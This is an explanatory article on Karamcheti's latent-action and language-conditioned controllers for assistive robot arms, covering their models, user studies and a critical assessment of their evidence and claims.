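# Siddharth Karamcheti's work on latent actions and language for steering assistive robot arms

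## What is a latent action, and why steer a robot arm with one?

An assistive robot arm is a motorized arm, often mounted on a wheelchair, that lets a person with a physical disability eat, pour a drink or open a door without a caregiver's help. The user steers it with a control device such as a joystick, which roboticists call teleoperation. Much of the difficulty is that the arm can move in many more ways than the joystick can. A latent action is a command of one or two numbers that a learned model expands into a full movement of the arm, so a single push of the joystick can tip a cup or bring a fork down onto a piece of food.

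Siddharth Karamcheti worked on latent actions between 2021 and 2023, as a doctoral student at Stanford. According to his Georgia Tech faculty page, he completed the doctorate in 2025 and is now an assistant professor there. Three of his papers matter most here. *Learning Visually Guided Latent Actions for Assistive Teleoperation* (Karamcheti, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) added camera input to the controller. *LILA* (Karamcheti, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) added instructions in ordinary language, and its 2023 successor, LILAC, added corrections during the task. All three build on earlier work by Dylan Losey, Dorsa Sadigh and others at Stanford. Losey also co-authored the first paper, but not LILA.

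### Six directions and a two-axis joystick

A robot's hand can move along three axes (left-right, forward-back, up-down) and rotate in three ways (roll, pitch and yaw). These six independent ways of moving are called degrees of freedom (DoF). The arms in Karamcheti's studies have seven, one per joint, but the joystick that controls them has only one or two. Some teleoperation systems avoid this mismatch by copying the movements of the operator's own arm, but someone who cannot make those movements can't use them.

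The usual workaround is mode switching. In *HARMONIC*, Newman, Aronson and colleagues (2018) describe a typical arrangement in which the user presses a button to cycle the joystick through three modes. The first moves the hand in x and y, the second controls z and yaw, and the third controls pitch and roll. Steering the hand directly like this is called end-effector control. It lets the user control every direction, but no more than two at once.

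*Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates mode switching with a user who wants to cut a piece of tofu and pick it up with a fork. They line the fork up in x-y mode, switch to roll-pitch to turn it for cutting, switch to z-yaw to press down, go back to roll-pitch to set the fork upright, and return to z-yaw to stab. One bite takes four switches, assuming no mistakes. *Learning State Conditioned Linear Mappings for Low-Dimensional Control of Robotic Manipulators* (Przystupa, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found opening a door or picking up an object took 30 to 60 switches. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls mode switching "the current control standard".

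One way to lighten the load is to keep the modes but automate the switching, as *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does with a large language model. An older approach is shared autonomy, in which the person's input and the robot's own computation together determine each movement. Typically the software has a short list of possible targets, infers from the joystick which one the user is heading for, and adds a push in that direction. This helps when the user is choosing between two glasses, but much less when they are deciding how full to pour one, because the amount can vary continuously. Latent actions address continuous choices like this by changing what the joystick controls.

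### Learning what the joystick should mean

Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues introduced the method in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (2019), which appeared at a robotics conference in 2020. Their running example is an arm that pours water.

First, someone (a caregiver, say) takes hold of the arm and guides it through carrying a cup and pouring from it. At every moment the robot records its state $s$, which in the simplest case is the angles of its joints, and its action $a$, the speeds at which those joints are turning. A demonstration is a string of such pairs, $(s_0, a_0), (s_1, a_1), \ldots$

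Next, the researchers train a conditional autoencoder on the pairs. This is two neural networks in a row. The encoder takes $s$ and $a$ and compresses them to $z$, which has only as many numbers as the joystick has axes. The decoder $\phi$ takes $z$, together with the state $s$, and tries to rebuild the original action. Training adjusts both networks to shrink the reconstruction error

$$\|a - \phi(z, s)\|^2.$$

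The model has to compress seven joint speeds into two numbers. It can do this with little loss only because the demonstrations cover a small part of what the arm could do. In the pouring example, one number ends up moving the cup across the table while keeping it level, and the other tilts it. The user studies used a variational version of the model, which adds a penalty for values of $z$ that stray from a standard bell curve. The penalty discourages a mapping in which a slight tilt of the stick empties the cup.

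The researchers then match the learned dimensions to the joystick's axes by hand, for instance by assigning pouring to the up-down axis. After that they discard the encoder, because it summarizes a known action, and during control the action isn't known yet. The joystick reading takes the place of $z$. At each time step the robot computes $\phi(z_t, s_t)$, carries out the resulting movement, reads its new state and repeats.

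The decoder needs the state $s$ because the same stick movement should do different things in different situations. When the robot is holding a full cup over a glass, pressing down on the stick should pour. When its hand is empty, the same press should do something else, such as reach for the cup. Two numbers cannot label every useful movement in a kitchen, but only a few movements are useful in any one situation, so the decoder can reuse the labels.

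Simulations support this. Losey and colleagues had a simulated five-joint arm trace a sine wave under the control of a single number. They compared their models with principal component analysis, a standard technique that here gives one fixed linear mapping for all states. Autoencoders without access to the state had 98 to 100% of its reconstruction error, while the two versions with access had 1.4% and 3.7%. In another simulated task, a two-number controller moved the hand along and between circles. The angle between the two learned directions averaged 72 to 74 degrees with the state and 27 to 34 degrees without it (90 would be ideal). A user would find two nearly parallel directions hard to tell apart.

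### Three properties of a usable mapping

A controller with low reconstruction error can still be unpleasant to use, so Losey and colleagues define three further properties. The notation $\mathcal{T}(s, a)$ means the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$.

- Controllability: the user can get from anywhere in the demonstrations to anywhere else in them. For every pair of demonstrated states $s_i$ and $s_j$ there is a sequence of inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ that takes the arm from the first to the second, each step following $s_k = \mathcal{T}(s_{k-1}, \phi(z_{k-1}, s_{k-1}))$.
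- Consistency: the same push does similar things in nearby states. Take two states less than $\delta$ apart, give the same input $z$ in both, and call the states that follow $s_1'$ and $s_2'$. Then $d_M(s_1', s_2')$ must stay below $\epsilon$, where $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are fixed positive numbers and $d_M$ measures whatever matters for the task, such as the angle of the cup.
- Scaling: a bigger push gives a bigger movement. Formally, $\|s - s'\| \to \infty$ as $\|z\| \to \infty$, where $s'$ is the next state. No real arm or joystick goes to infinity, so this is best read as an ideal.

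Controllability covers only states that appear in the demonstrations, and the training procedure encourages these properties without guaranteeing them. Przystupa and colleagues, an independent group at the University of Alberta, mainly object that conditional autoencoders are hard to analyze, so researchers have to check by experiment whether a trained model behaves well. In their alternative, a network outputs a small matrix for each state, and this matrix converts the joystick reading into joint speeds, so doubling the push doubles the speeds. They also prove, under some conditions on the network, that reversing the stick brings the arm closer to where it started. In their tests, people did better on a pick-and-place task with this method than with a conditional autoencoder based on Karamcheti's published code.

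### The marshmallow and the apple pie

Losey and colleagues ran two user studies on a seven-DoF arm. The first used a task from the HARMONIC dataset, in which the user positions a fork above one of three marshmallows. Newman and colleagues had recorded 24 people doing this under four levels of shared autonomy, from pure mode switching to a robot that used the person's joystick input only to guess the target. In the new study, ten participants from Stanford each made five attempts with latent actions and no other help. They reached the right marshmallow in 44 of 50 trials, a higher rate than at any of the four earlier levels. They also took less time and used the joystick less than people had at the best of those levels, where the robot's assistance carried twice the weight of the user's input.

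This evidence is weaker than it looks. The ten participants never tried the baselines, whose results came from other people in another city using a different, six-DoF arm. The significance tests have 158 degrees of freedom, though only 34 people took part across the two studies, so the analysis evidently counted repeated trials by one person as independent. The decoder was also trained on demonstrations of this same task, and the movements it produced kept the fork in a region above the plate, where all the targets were.

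The cooking study is better designed, because all eleven participants used both methods. They made a mock apple pie by pouring eggs and flour into a bowl, adding an apple, disposing of the containers or putting them back, and stirring. End-effector control used two two-axis joysticks and a button that switched between moving and turning the hand. Latent-action control used one joystick and a decoder trained on less than seven minutes of demonstrations. With latent actions, participants finished sooner and used the joystick less (p < .001 for both), and they rated the task as easier and the motion as more natural.

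Yet participants showed no clear preference for either method, which surprised the researchers. In the questionnaires, they said they enjoyed the greater freedom of end-effector control. That seems reasonable, because at any instant a two-number decoder offers only a small subset of the movements the arm could make, and the demonstrations determine which ones.

While trying to pour flour, one participant accidentally rotated the arm upside down and could not steer it back. Nobody had demonstrated anything from that position. In such a state, a decoder still produces some movement for every push, but its training does not make those movements sensible, and Losey and colleagues report that the controls became erratic. With mode switching, the same user could have turned the hand back, slowly. The researchers concluded that robots should not always rely on latent actions. Their 2021 article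 suggests falling back on end-effector control for an unfamiliar task, recording what the user does and retraining on it, but leaves the details to future work.

The speed advantage depends on the task too. Wang and colleagues had 11 non-disabled people test the Alberta group's matrix method against ordinary mode switching. Moving a banana to a bowl took an average of 51 seconds with the learned controller and 107 with mode switching, but opening a cabinet took 184 seconds with the learned controller and 93 with mode switching. The learned controller was slower over the three tasks combined, and the researchers suspect that two dimensions gave users too little control in the harder ones.

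### Assistance, personal settings and two disabled users

Latent actions and shared autonomy are compatible, and in 2020 Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, put them together. Their robot executes a blend,

$$a = (1 - \alpha)\, a_h + \alpha\, a_r,$$

where $a_h$ is the decoded joystick command, $a_r$ is a movement towards the likely goals, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The software keeps a probability for each goal, updates it from the user's inputs, and feeds it to the decoder along with the state. While the goal is uncertain, left and right choose between plates. Once the robot has settled on the tofu, left and right adjust the fork.

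The robot can settle on the wrong plate. In simulations, users who changed their minds late could not switch to the other goal, because by then no push of the stick led to it. Jeon and colleagues fixed this by adding a training term that rewards the model for keeping every goal reachable from every state. They then tested latent actions with assistance on ten able-bodied students, who cut tofu and dressed a marshmallow with icing and rice. The combination was the fastest of four conditions, which included latent actions alone and assistance alone.

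The 2021 journal article combines this with personal alignment. People disagree about whether pushing the joystick right should mean cut or stab, so the robot shows the user a few movements and asks which push they would expect to cause each one. Another model, $z = f(u, c)$, translates the raw joystick input $u$ into the latent action $z$, given the context $c$. So that the model needs only a few answers, Losey and colleagues also train it to meet general expectations, such as opposite pushes canceling out. Ten volunteers performed better with the personalized controller and clearly preferred it.

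The article also reports this early work's only test with people who might need such an arm. Two disabled men, one aged 28 with three years' experience of assistive arms and the other aged 42 with two years' experience, operated the Stanford robot from home during the pandemic, using an on-screen joystick and live video. They cut a slice off a block of tofu and made a dessert by stabbing a marshmallow, scooping it through icing and dipping it in sprinkles. The dessert took each of them more than five minutes with end-effector control and less than two with latent actions plus assistance. Both found the new method easier, though one said the joystick directions were "a little bit confusing" for the first minute or two.

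The difference is large, even though both men were already used to something like end-effector control. But only two people took part, and video delay and poor depth perception may have affected the results. The end-effector condition also had no robot assistance, so the test cannot separate the effect of latent actions from that of shared autonomy. The test left out the personal alignment for lack of time.

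### What the decoder could not tell apart

Everything so far assumes that $s$ contains the information the robot needs. In the camera paper, Karamcheti and colleagues point out that earlier systems got the positions of objects from hard-coded values or from perfect knowledge of the scene. That works on a laboratory table, but at home someone would have to re-enter the location of everything in the fridge after each trip to the shops.

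LILA, by Karamcheti and colleagues, addresses a second problem, which remains even when the decoder receives the locations of objects. Suppose the hand is next to a jug of milk. The user may want to lift it, shift it aside or pour from it. The arm and the jug are in the same positions in all three cases, so a decoder that receives only the state can't distinguish them, and two joystick axes are too few to offer them all at once. The decoder also needs information about what the user intends, which the user can give by saying it.

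## How does the robot take account of the objects in front of it?

The decoder can adapt to objects only if the state $s$ contains information about them. In the camera paper, Karamcheti and colleagues get that information from an ordinary color camera mounted at a fixed point relative to the arm. They also simplify the problem by giving each type of object a single task. A can of SPAM always had to go south across the table, and a Rubik's Cube always had to go south-west. The object's type and position therefore determine the kind of movement needed, so the latent action $z$ can be a single number, which the user controls with a one-axis joystick.

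### Three ways to turn an image into numbers

A raw image is a bad input for a small decoder. Even a 200-by-200-pixel color image has 120,000 numbers, very few of which matter for pushing a can. Karamcheti and colleagues compared three ways of condensing the image into a short list of numbers, which they appended to the seven joint angles $s_{\text{joint}}$ ($\oplus$ means joining two lists end to end).

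- End-to-end: a convolutional neural network, the standard kind for images, turns the picture into a list of features $f$. It starts untrained and learns together with the autoencoder, from the demonstrations alone. The state is $s = s_{\text{joint}} \oplus f$.
- Localization-only: the same kind of network produces a list $g$, but the researchers supply the object's true type $c$, so the network only has to work out where the object is. The state is $s = s_{\text{joint}} \oplus g \oplus c$.
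- Detector: the researchers first train YOLO-v5, a widely used object-detection network, on labeled images. It outputs the object's type $c$ and its position $(x, y)$, and they keep it fixed while they train the autoencoder. The state is $s = s_{\text{joint}} \oplus c \oplus [x, y]$.

The type code $c$ has one slot for each known type, with a 1 in the slot for the detected type and 0s in the others. With four types, the detector's whole state is only 7 + 4 + 2 = 13 numbers.

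This helps because demonstrations are scarce, at most ten per object. The 13 numbers have fixed meanings before anyone records a demonstration, so the model only has to learn how the arm's movement depends on them. An untrained image network also has to learn to find the can, using the same few demonstrations that teach the decoder to push it. It gets no labels for the can's position, only indirect feedback from the error in the reconstructed joint speeds.

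A detector is also easier to check, because a person can see when it places a cup at the wrong end of the table but can't interpret a list of learned features. Karamcheti and colleagues consider this important for an arm that works close to people.

### Two demonstrations against ten

To compare the three encodings, the researchers used a simulated arm and replaced the person with a simple program. At each step the program tries a range of joystick values and picks the one that brings the arm closest to a target pose:

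$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \left\| w - \left(s_{\text{joint}} + \phi(z, s)\, dt\right) \right\|.$$

Here $w$ is the target set of joint angles and $dt$ is the length of the time step. A push needs two targets, one just before the hand touches the object and one at the end of the push. The program steers toward the first target for 15 seconds, then toward the second until the trial ends at 30 seconds. The score is the distance between the arm's final joint angles and the second target.

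The arm had to push bread, a soda can, a milk carton and a glass bottle, each in its own direction (east, south, south-west or west). A motion planner supplied the demonstrations. The researchers trained each model on one demonstration per object, then on two, and so on up to ten, and averaged the results over ten runs.

The detector-based model had a lower error with two demonstrations per object than either alternative had with ten. In the example trajectories, the end-to-end model trained on ten demonstrations never touched the bread, while the localization-only model touched it but did not push it far enough. Surprisingly, the localization-only model did no better than the end-to-end one despite knowing the object's true type, which suggests that finding the object was the harder part.

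The comparison of two demonstrations against ten leaves out the detector's other training data. The detector also learned from 1,000 simulated scenes labeled with each object's type and position, while the other image networks had no such labels. The experiment therefore shows that labeled images can make up for missing demonstrations, which is useful if labeling takes less effort than guiding an arm by hand. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the compact state and how much from the extra data. A convolutional network pretrained on the same 1,000 scenes might have narrowed the gap.

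Also, unlike a person, the simulated operator has the exact target angles and can try every joystick value before choosing one. A low error means the decoder offered a good movement at each step, but a person might still have trouble finding it.

### Teaching the robot a new object

Karamcheti and colleagues then tested whether the decoder could reuse what it had learned when they introduced a cereal box. One model learned only from demonstrations with the box, between one and five of them. Another, the transfer model, learned from these plus all 40 demonstrations with the original objects. The researchers tried three tasks:

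- Seen: push the box south, which the decoder had already learned to do with another object.
- Near: push it south-east, a new direction that resembles the old ones.
- Far: move the hand around the box in a circle, which is unlike anything in the original set.

On the seen task, the transfer model had a very low error after a single demonstration. On the near task, it did better than the model trained from scratch at every number of demonstrations from one to five. On the far task, it did much worse than the model trained from scratch after one demonstration. A likely reason is that training minimizes the error over all the examples, and only one showed circling while 40 showed pushing. With a second demonstration the disadvantage disappeared, and the transfer model did better from then on.

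The cereal box was new only to the decoder; the detector's training images already included it, because a detector can't report a type of object it has never learned. In *Visual Latent Actions*, the guide to their published code, Karamcheti, Zhai and colleagues (2021) list the steps for setting up the system: photographing and labeling the objects in the robot's workspace, recording three to ten demonstrations for each task or object, training the decoder, and starting to steer.

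This qualifies the paper's example of a fridge after a shopping trip. Nobody has to enter the new location of a jar that the system already recognizes, but if someone buys an unfamiliar kind of jar, somebody has to take pictures, label them, guide the arm through the new task and retrain both networks. Wang and colleagues object more broadly that with learned controllers, including this one, defining suitable mappings for every task a user might want "could be intractable".

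### Nine people and a soup can

The user study took place during the pandemic, when only people with existing access to the robotics lab could take part. The nine volunteers had an average age of 24, and eight had operated a robot remotely before. They used a one-axis joystick to control a real seven-DoF Franka arm in three ways: with the detector-based decoder, the localization-only decoder, and end-effector control. The researchers left out the end-to-end model.

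The researchers trained the detector on 90 labeled images of the lab table and checked it on 10 more, with about two to four objects in each image. They also guided the arm by hand through nine demonstrations for each of four known objects: the SPAM, the Rubik's Cube, a cup and a stuffed animal. The new object was a can of Campbell's soup, with three demonstrations for each of the seen, near and far tasks. Participants could practice as often as they liked with the object at one fixed spot, and then the researchers moved it elsewhere for two scored trials. A trial counted as a success if the user pushed the object a set distance in the right direction.

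In the introduction, Karamcheti and colleagues write that their controller "significantly outperforms other control strategies in terms of success rate". The results section supports this claim for the comparison with the localization-only decoder, which did worse on every measure. That decoder often steered the hand to a completely wrong point on the table and had a 0% success rate on some tasks, although it worked reliably on two of the harder tasks.

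The claim is too strong for the comparison with end-effector control. The researchers were surprised by how well end-effector control did, especially on the seen task, and they report no significance test for the difference in success rates. They offer two explanations. Three real demonstrations may have been too few to train the decoder properly, and pushing a can south takes so few inputs that a learned controller helps the user little.

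The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the simulation, where one demonstration was enough for the same task. Hand-guided demonstrations are probably less regular than those from a motion planner, and a real camera is less predictable than a simulated one. Either way, the low number of demonstrations needed in simulation doesn't apply directly to a real arm.

The survey results are clearer. Participants rated the detector-based decoder above end-effector control on every item, most notably ease of use, helpfulness, intuitiveness and whether they would use it again. This may be because the learned controller moved smoothly, while the recorded paths for end-effector control were jagged and blocky, as expected when a one-axis joystick moves the hand in one direction at a time. In the abstract, Karamcheti and colleagues make the more careful claim that structured visual input improves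 performance with few demonstrations and that users prefer it. The study supports this claim much better than it supports a general advantage over mode switching.

The comparison used pushing tasks and a single joystick axis, which also limits how far its results apply to mode switching in general. Wang and colleagues later improved mode switching itself with Point and Go, in which the user swings the robot's wrist to point the gripper, then pushes the stick forward to move in that direction. In the same study that tested the Alberta group's matrix method, participants with a three-axis joystick averaged 77 seconds per task with Point and Go, compared with 112 with ordinary mode switching and 127 with the matrix method. Point and Go needs no camera, demonstrations or training. It has not been compared with the camera-based controller, but it is a stronger baseline for learned controllers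 than the mode switching used in the 2021 study.

### Problems the camera did not solve

The camera-based system takes one picture at the start of each attempt and uses the detected position until the end. Karamcheti and colleagues found that processing images continuously slowed down the simulated controller and brought little benefit. That is plausible for these tasks, because the joint angles already indicate how far the push has progressed. But if the can rolls away or someone moves it, the decoder still uses the old position. The user can see the problem but has few ways to correct for it with one joystick axis. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed objects would stay mostly still, and they left moving objects to future work.

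Better vision doesn't fix the decoder's problems either. When Przystupa and colleagues tested their version without the camera, they found that the arm could move when nobody was touching the joystick, because training does not force $\phi(0, s)$ to be zero. Poses far from the demonstrations again caused problems, and sometimes every push seemed to move the hand away from the target. In a second study, 14 people had to pick up a cup of beans, pour it into a bowl and put the cup back. They succeeded significantly less often with the autoencoder than with mode switching. Stopping the arm whenever the user releases the joystick would fix the unwanted movement, but it would not help with unfamiliar poses. Przystupa and colleagues suspect that earlier studies relied on workarounds of this kind.

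More recent systems use the camera throughout the task. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a person's gamepad commands with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. On a real arm, the model plans from new images about twice a second and acts alone whenever the user gives no input. Thirteen able-bodied people used it to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The model alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts, and people steering without it succeeded in 34.5%. The three ways of combining them succeeded in 64 to 77%. Despite the model's large-scale pretraining, its success rate in simulation fell sharply as the researchers moved the target object away from its usual position.

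Zhou and colleagues also tested their system at home with an experienced user who has quadriplegia, and report equal or better success in less time. One person is little evidence, but the 2021 camera study had no participants who regularly used an assistive arm. Its nine participants were young and nearly all had experience with robots, so their results can show that the controls are learnable, but not how well they suit someone who depends on the arm every day. Karamcheti and colleagues list testing with such users as a priority for future work.

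The compact state has room for the type and position of only one object. When several are in view, something has to determine which one the user means, and Karamcheti and colleagues do not explain how. The state also omits the object's height and orientation, which matter little for pushing a can across a table but a lot for grasping a mug by its handle. *No, to the Right*, the LILAC paper (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023), keeps a short list of positions but includes every object in the scene and adds height.

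With either the camera or the detector, each object still has only one task, so the robot can only move SPAM south. Karamcheti and his co-authors turned to language to remove this restriction.

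## How does an instruction change what the joystick does, and did it help?

With LILA (Language-Informed Latent Actions), the user gives an instruction in ordinary words and then steers. For the milk jug, an instruction to pour might make one joystick axis tilt the jug and the other raise and lower it, while an instruction to move the jug aside would make the same two axes slide it across the table.

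### Four tips of a cross

Karamcheti and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy example in which the user starts at the center of a cross and steers to one of its four tips with a one-axis joystick. All four trips begin in the same place, so the decoder can't determine the destination from the state. The researchers trained three models, each on 100 demonstrations spread over the four trips. With one axis and no language, the success rate was 0%. Adding an instruction solved the problem, and so did adding a second axis without language.

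An instruction can therefore replace an extra joystick axis. Adding an axis is simpler for moving along a cross, but in a kitchen with dozens of tasks, someone would have to keep redesigning the controller. Describing a new task in words requires no new hardware.

The researchers say success is impossible here with one axis and no language, which is slightly too strong. The decoder is nonlinear, so it could in principle assign a different tip to each quarter of the stick's travel. But nothing in the training encourages that layout, and people would probably find it awkward.

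### How the instruction enters the network

LILA gives both halves of the autoencoder an extra input, the instruction $u$. The encoder compresses a recorded action to $z = \text{Enc}(s, u, a)$, and the decoder rebuilds the action as $\text{Dec}(s, u, z)$. Training minimizes the average squared error over all $N$ recorded moments, where $z_i$ is the encoder's output for moment $i$:

$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| a_i - \text{Dec}(s_i, u_i, z_i) \right\|^2.$$

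Each moment of a demonstration is paired with an instruction, so the decoder can learn different movements for the same arm position. During control, the joystick again supplies $z$.

The state $s$ consists of the seven joint angles. LILA doesn't use the earlier controller's camera input, so the decoder has no direct information about where objects are. It can steer toward the cereal bowl only because the demonstrations went there. If someone moved the bowl, the joystick would presumably still lead toward the old spot. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest adding camera input in future work.

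The researchers used a small pretrained language model, a version of RoBERTa, to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers that a network can use. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers first tried appending this list to the decoder's other inputs, which are seven joint angles and two joystick values, but the model's error did not fall during training.

They then switched to feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, had used this technique to answer questions about images. In LILA's decoder, the joint angles and joystick values pass through one layer of the network, which produces a list of numbers $h$. A separate small network reads the instruction and outputs a multiplier $\gamma$ and an offset $\beta$ for each number in $h$. The decoder computes

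$$h' = \gamma \odot h + \beta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry, and passes $h'$ to its remaining layers.

Here is an invented example with only two numbers. Say that a certain arm position and joystick push give $h = (2, 1)$.

- For "lift the jug", the instruction network outputs $\gamma = (1, 0)$ and $\beta = (0, 3)$, so $h' = (2, 3)$.
- For "pour the milk", it outputs $\gamma = (-2, 1)$ and $\beta = (0, 0)$, so $h' = (-4, 1)$.

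The remaining layers receive different numbers, so the same push can produce different movements. With the lifting instruction, the second number stays at 3 however the user moves the stick, because its multiplier is zero. With the pouring instruction, the first number responds to the stick twice as strongly as before and in the opposite direction.

Perez and colleagues note that appending extra information to a layer's input is equivalent to using only an offset. An offset shifts a number by the same amount wherever the stick is, while a multiplier changes how strongly the stick affects that number. A multiplier therefore suits a controller that has to give the same push different meanings. Later layers can partly make up for a missing multiplier, so appending the sentence might work in principle, but it did not work with this little data.

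### Seventy-five sentences

To collect realistic instructions, Karamcheti and colleagues showed videos of the demonstrations to 30 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers wrote a short instruction for each video without being told what the objects or tasks were called. Some answers were unusable. To avoid the bias of choosing by hand, the researchers used the language model's numerical representations of the sentences to measure how far each worker's sentences were, on average, from the typical sentence for the same video. They kept the 15 workers with the smallest distances, which gave them 15 sentences for each of five tasks.

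The filter removed garbled text such as "the human the robot to take bowl". It also removed one worker's instruction to move left about 10 inches, lower the arm and close the claw, which was sensible but unlike what the other workers wrote.

When a user gives LILA a new instruction, the system finds the most similar of the 75 training sentences and gives that to the decoder instead. A wrong match gives the user the joystick controls for a different task. One participant in the user study entered "yellow in purple", which the system matched to a sentence about putting the yellow banana into the purple basket. Another wrote a long instruction that ended with placing the cereal bowl "on the try", and the system matched it correctly despite the typo. For four of the five tasks, the system matched every participant's instruction to the right task. For the fifth, pouring into the cereal bowl, it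 matched 67% correctly, but that is only a handful of sentences because each participant did two tasks.

Retrieval protects the decoder from unfamiliar input, so an odd phrase can't trigger untested behavior. But the system can't reject a request. If someone asked it to open a window, it would choose whichever breakfast task had the most similar description. The problem came up with the imitation-learning system, which used the same retrieval step. One participant gave it a series of small commands, including "Move right one inch", and it could only match them to instructions for whole tasks.

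In effect, the language in LILA selects one of five tasks. Five labeled buttons would have given the decoder much the same information, but the study did not test them. Karamcheti and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing language as a way to distinguish known tasks and reporting no ability to generalize to new ones. Words have an advantage over buttons when there are many tasks or when the user doesn't know what the designer called them, but that advantage is small with five tasks.

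### Demonstrations that go backwards

The researchers recorded the demonstrations by moving the arm by hand, reversing some of the motions in each task. For the banana, they reached toward it, pulled back to the starting position, then reached again and grasped it. They lifted it, lowered it, and then carried it to the basket.

The repeated movements are meant to make the controls reversible. If the arm only moves toward the banana in the training data, the decoder has no example of moving away, and a user who overshoots may be unable to move the arm back with the joystick. With movement in both directions, the same arm position appears in the data with opposite actions. The autoencoder can reconstruct both only if $z$ encodes which way the arm was going, so pushing the stick one way comes to move the arm forward and pushing it the other way moves it back.

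Two additions to the training data also helped. One was to shift the recorded joint angles by a small random amount and recompute the action needed to reach the next recorded position:

$$a' = s_{i+1} - (s_i + \epsilon).$$

Some training examples teach the decoder to return to the demonstrated path after small errors. The decoder is also trained to give the same action for the same $z$ and instruction throughout a short stretch of a demonstration, which encourages the consistency property that Losey and colleagues had defined.

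### Ten students and a breakfast buffet

The user study had ten university students, with an average age of about 23. Four had operated a robot arm remotely before. Pandemic rules again limited who could take part. The seven-DoF Franka arm stood at a mock breakfast buffet with five tasks:

- put a banana in a purple basket
- lift the basket by its handles and put it on a tray
- move a cereal bowl to the tray
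- pour a cup of marbles, standing in for milk, into the bowl
- pour the marbles into a coffee cup

Each participant did two randomly chosen tasks with all three methods. With each method, they had three minutes of practice and two attempts at each task. That makes 40 attempts per method, or about eight for each task. With LILA, participants gave an instruction, which a member of the research team typed in, and steered with a two-axis joystick. With end-effector control, they used the same joystick and switched between three pairs of directions. With imitation learning, they gave an instruction and the robot acted alone.

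LILA learned from 15 demonstrations per task. With the same number, imitation learning could not even get the robot to reach for objects properly, so the researchers recorded 30 per task for it, which took two more hours.

The researchers scored four stages of each task: touching the object, grasping it, bringing it to its destination and completing the task. LILA had the highest success rate at every stage, and its lead over both other methods was statistically significant (p < .05). But its success rate dropped steeply at the last stage. Participants could often bring the cup to the bowl but had trouble with the precise movements needed to finish, such as pouring.

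Karamcheti and colleagues also measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to gauge how abrupt the motion was. LILA had less jerk than end-effector control, both in the participants' joystick inputs and in the movement of the robot's hand. Smooth motion matters when the robot is near people or full cups. But end-effector control requires users to stop, switch modes and start again, which makes their input jerky almost by definition, so this result largely reflects that difference between the methods.

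In the survey, participants rated LILA above both alternatives on most questions, and the differences were significant on several, including helpfulness and ease of completing tasks. The claim in the paper's discussion that participants preferred LILA "across the board" slightly overstates the reported results.

### Why did imitation learning do so badly?

The imitation learner failed after 30 demonstrations per task, which made it look like a weak baseline, so Karamcheti and colleagues investigated. They picked three of the tasks and trained both methods on ten demonstrations of each. With one of the researchers at the joystick, LILA completed all three tasks. The imitation learner moved toward the right objects but completed none. Tripling the number of randomly shifted examples helped slightly, and using five times as many brought no further gain. With 20 demonstrations per task, the imitation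 learner grasped the cup but didn't finish pouring, and with 30 it still couldn't complete the tasks.

The researchers attribute part of this to their own software. The program running the neural networks and the program driving the motors could not exchange messages at a regular rate, so the robot sometimes read its position too early or too late. It then chose a slightly wrong movement and ended up somewhere the demonstrations had not covered, where its next choice was worse. LILA had the same timing problem, but a person watching the arm could compensate. The comparison therefore depends partly on this laboratory setup. But timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because imitation learning also failed in the later LILAC study, where Cui and colleagues used different control software.

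LILA's training data gave it no unfair advantage, even though its demonstrations contained all those extra movements. When Karamcheti and colleagues retrained the imitation learner on LILA's demonstrations, it did worse. This makes sense because an imitation learner has no joystick input to indicate whether the arm should reach or back off, so it has no basis for choosing between two opposite actions for the same position. In the main study, the imitation learner also had 40% more recorded moments to learn from than LILA, even before the researchers added the shifted copies.

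Karamcheti and colleagues overstate how much less data LILA needs than imitation learning. They estimate that imitation learning would need 50 to 100 demonstrations per task, which they call "almost *two orders of magnitude*" more than LILA needed. LILA needed ten per task in this experiment, so the difference is five to ten times, or at most one order of magnitude. The estimate is also a guess, since the researchers stopped at 30 demonstrations. A fivefold to tenfold saving is still valuable when someone has to guide the arm through every demonstration by hand.

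In exchange for that saving, LILA's user has to steer throughout the task, while the imitation learner's user only gives an instruction. The comparison shows that a person can make up for what a model has failed to learn from a few demonstrations. The newer experiment by Zhou and colleagues, whose model starts with large-scale pretraining, gives better evidence that a person and a model do better together than either does alone. *Assistron* (2026) also compares shared control with the person alone and the model alone, with users rearranging objects by spoken and joystick commands. Its shared control halved the time people spent actively steering, compared with using the joystick alone.

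### Was it the language that helped?

Comparing LILA with the same system without instructions would measure the effect of language most directly. Karamcheti and colleagues trained such a model but left it out of the user study, arguing that nobody could complete a task with it. An expert user tried it on two tasks, moving the cereal bowl and pouring into the coffee mug. Once the robot's hand came near any object, the controls stopped making sense, and the expert never fully reached the target.

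This is good evidence that one decoder with two joystick axes can't handle all five tasks without being told which one the user wants, but weaker evidence for language in particular. A fairer comparison would have been with five separate decoders without language, one per task, each selected by a button. Karamcheti and colleagues published their demonstrations and training code, so another group with a similar arm could run this comparison.

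LILA's advantage over end-effector control is also less certain than the first study suggests. In *Shared Autonomy for Robotic Manipulation with Language Corrections*, Karamcheti, Palleti and colleagues reused LILA's tasks and data to test an early version of LILAC. An expert completed both test tasks with end-effector control but could not recover from overshooting with LILA. Five other people then each tried one task with all three methods. LILAC clearly beat LILA and had almost the same success rate as end-effector control. That seems to put end-effector control ahead of LILA, the reverse of the original study's result.

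Five people are too few to overturn a result from ten, and three of the five had operated robots before. The researchers suggest that having more practice than in earlier work helped participants with end-effector control, but both papers report three minutes of practice per method. They also suggest, more convincingly, that switching between modes is a relatively small drawback because most of these tasks don't require the user to move and rotate the hand at the same time.

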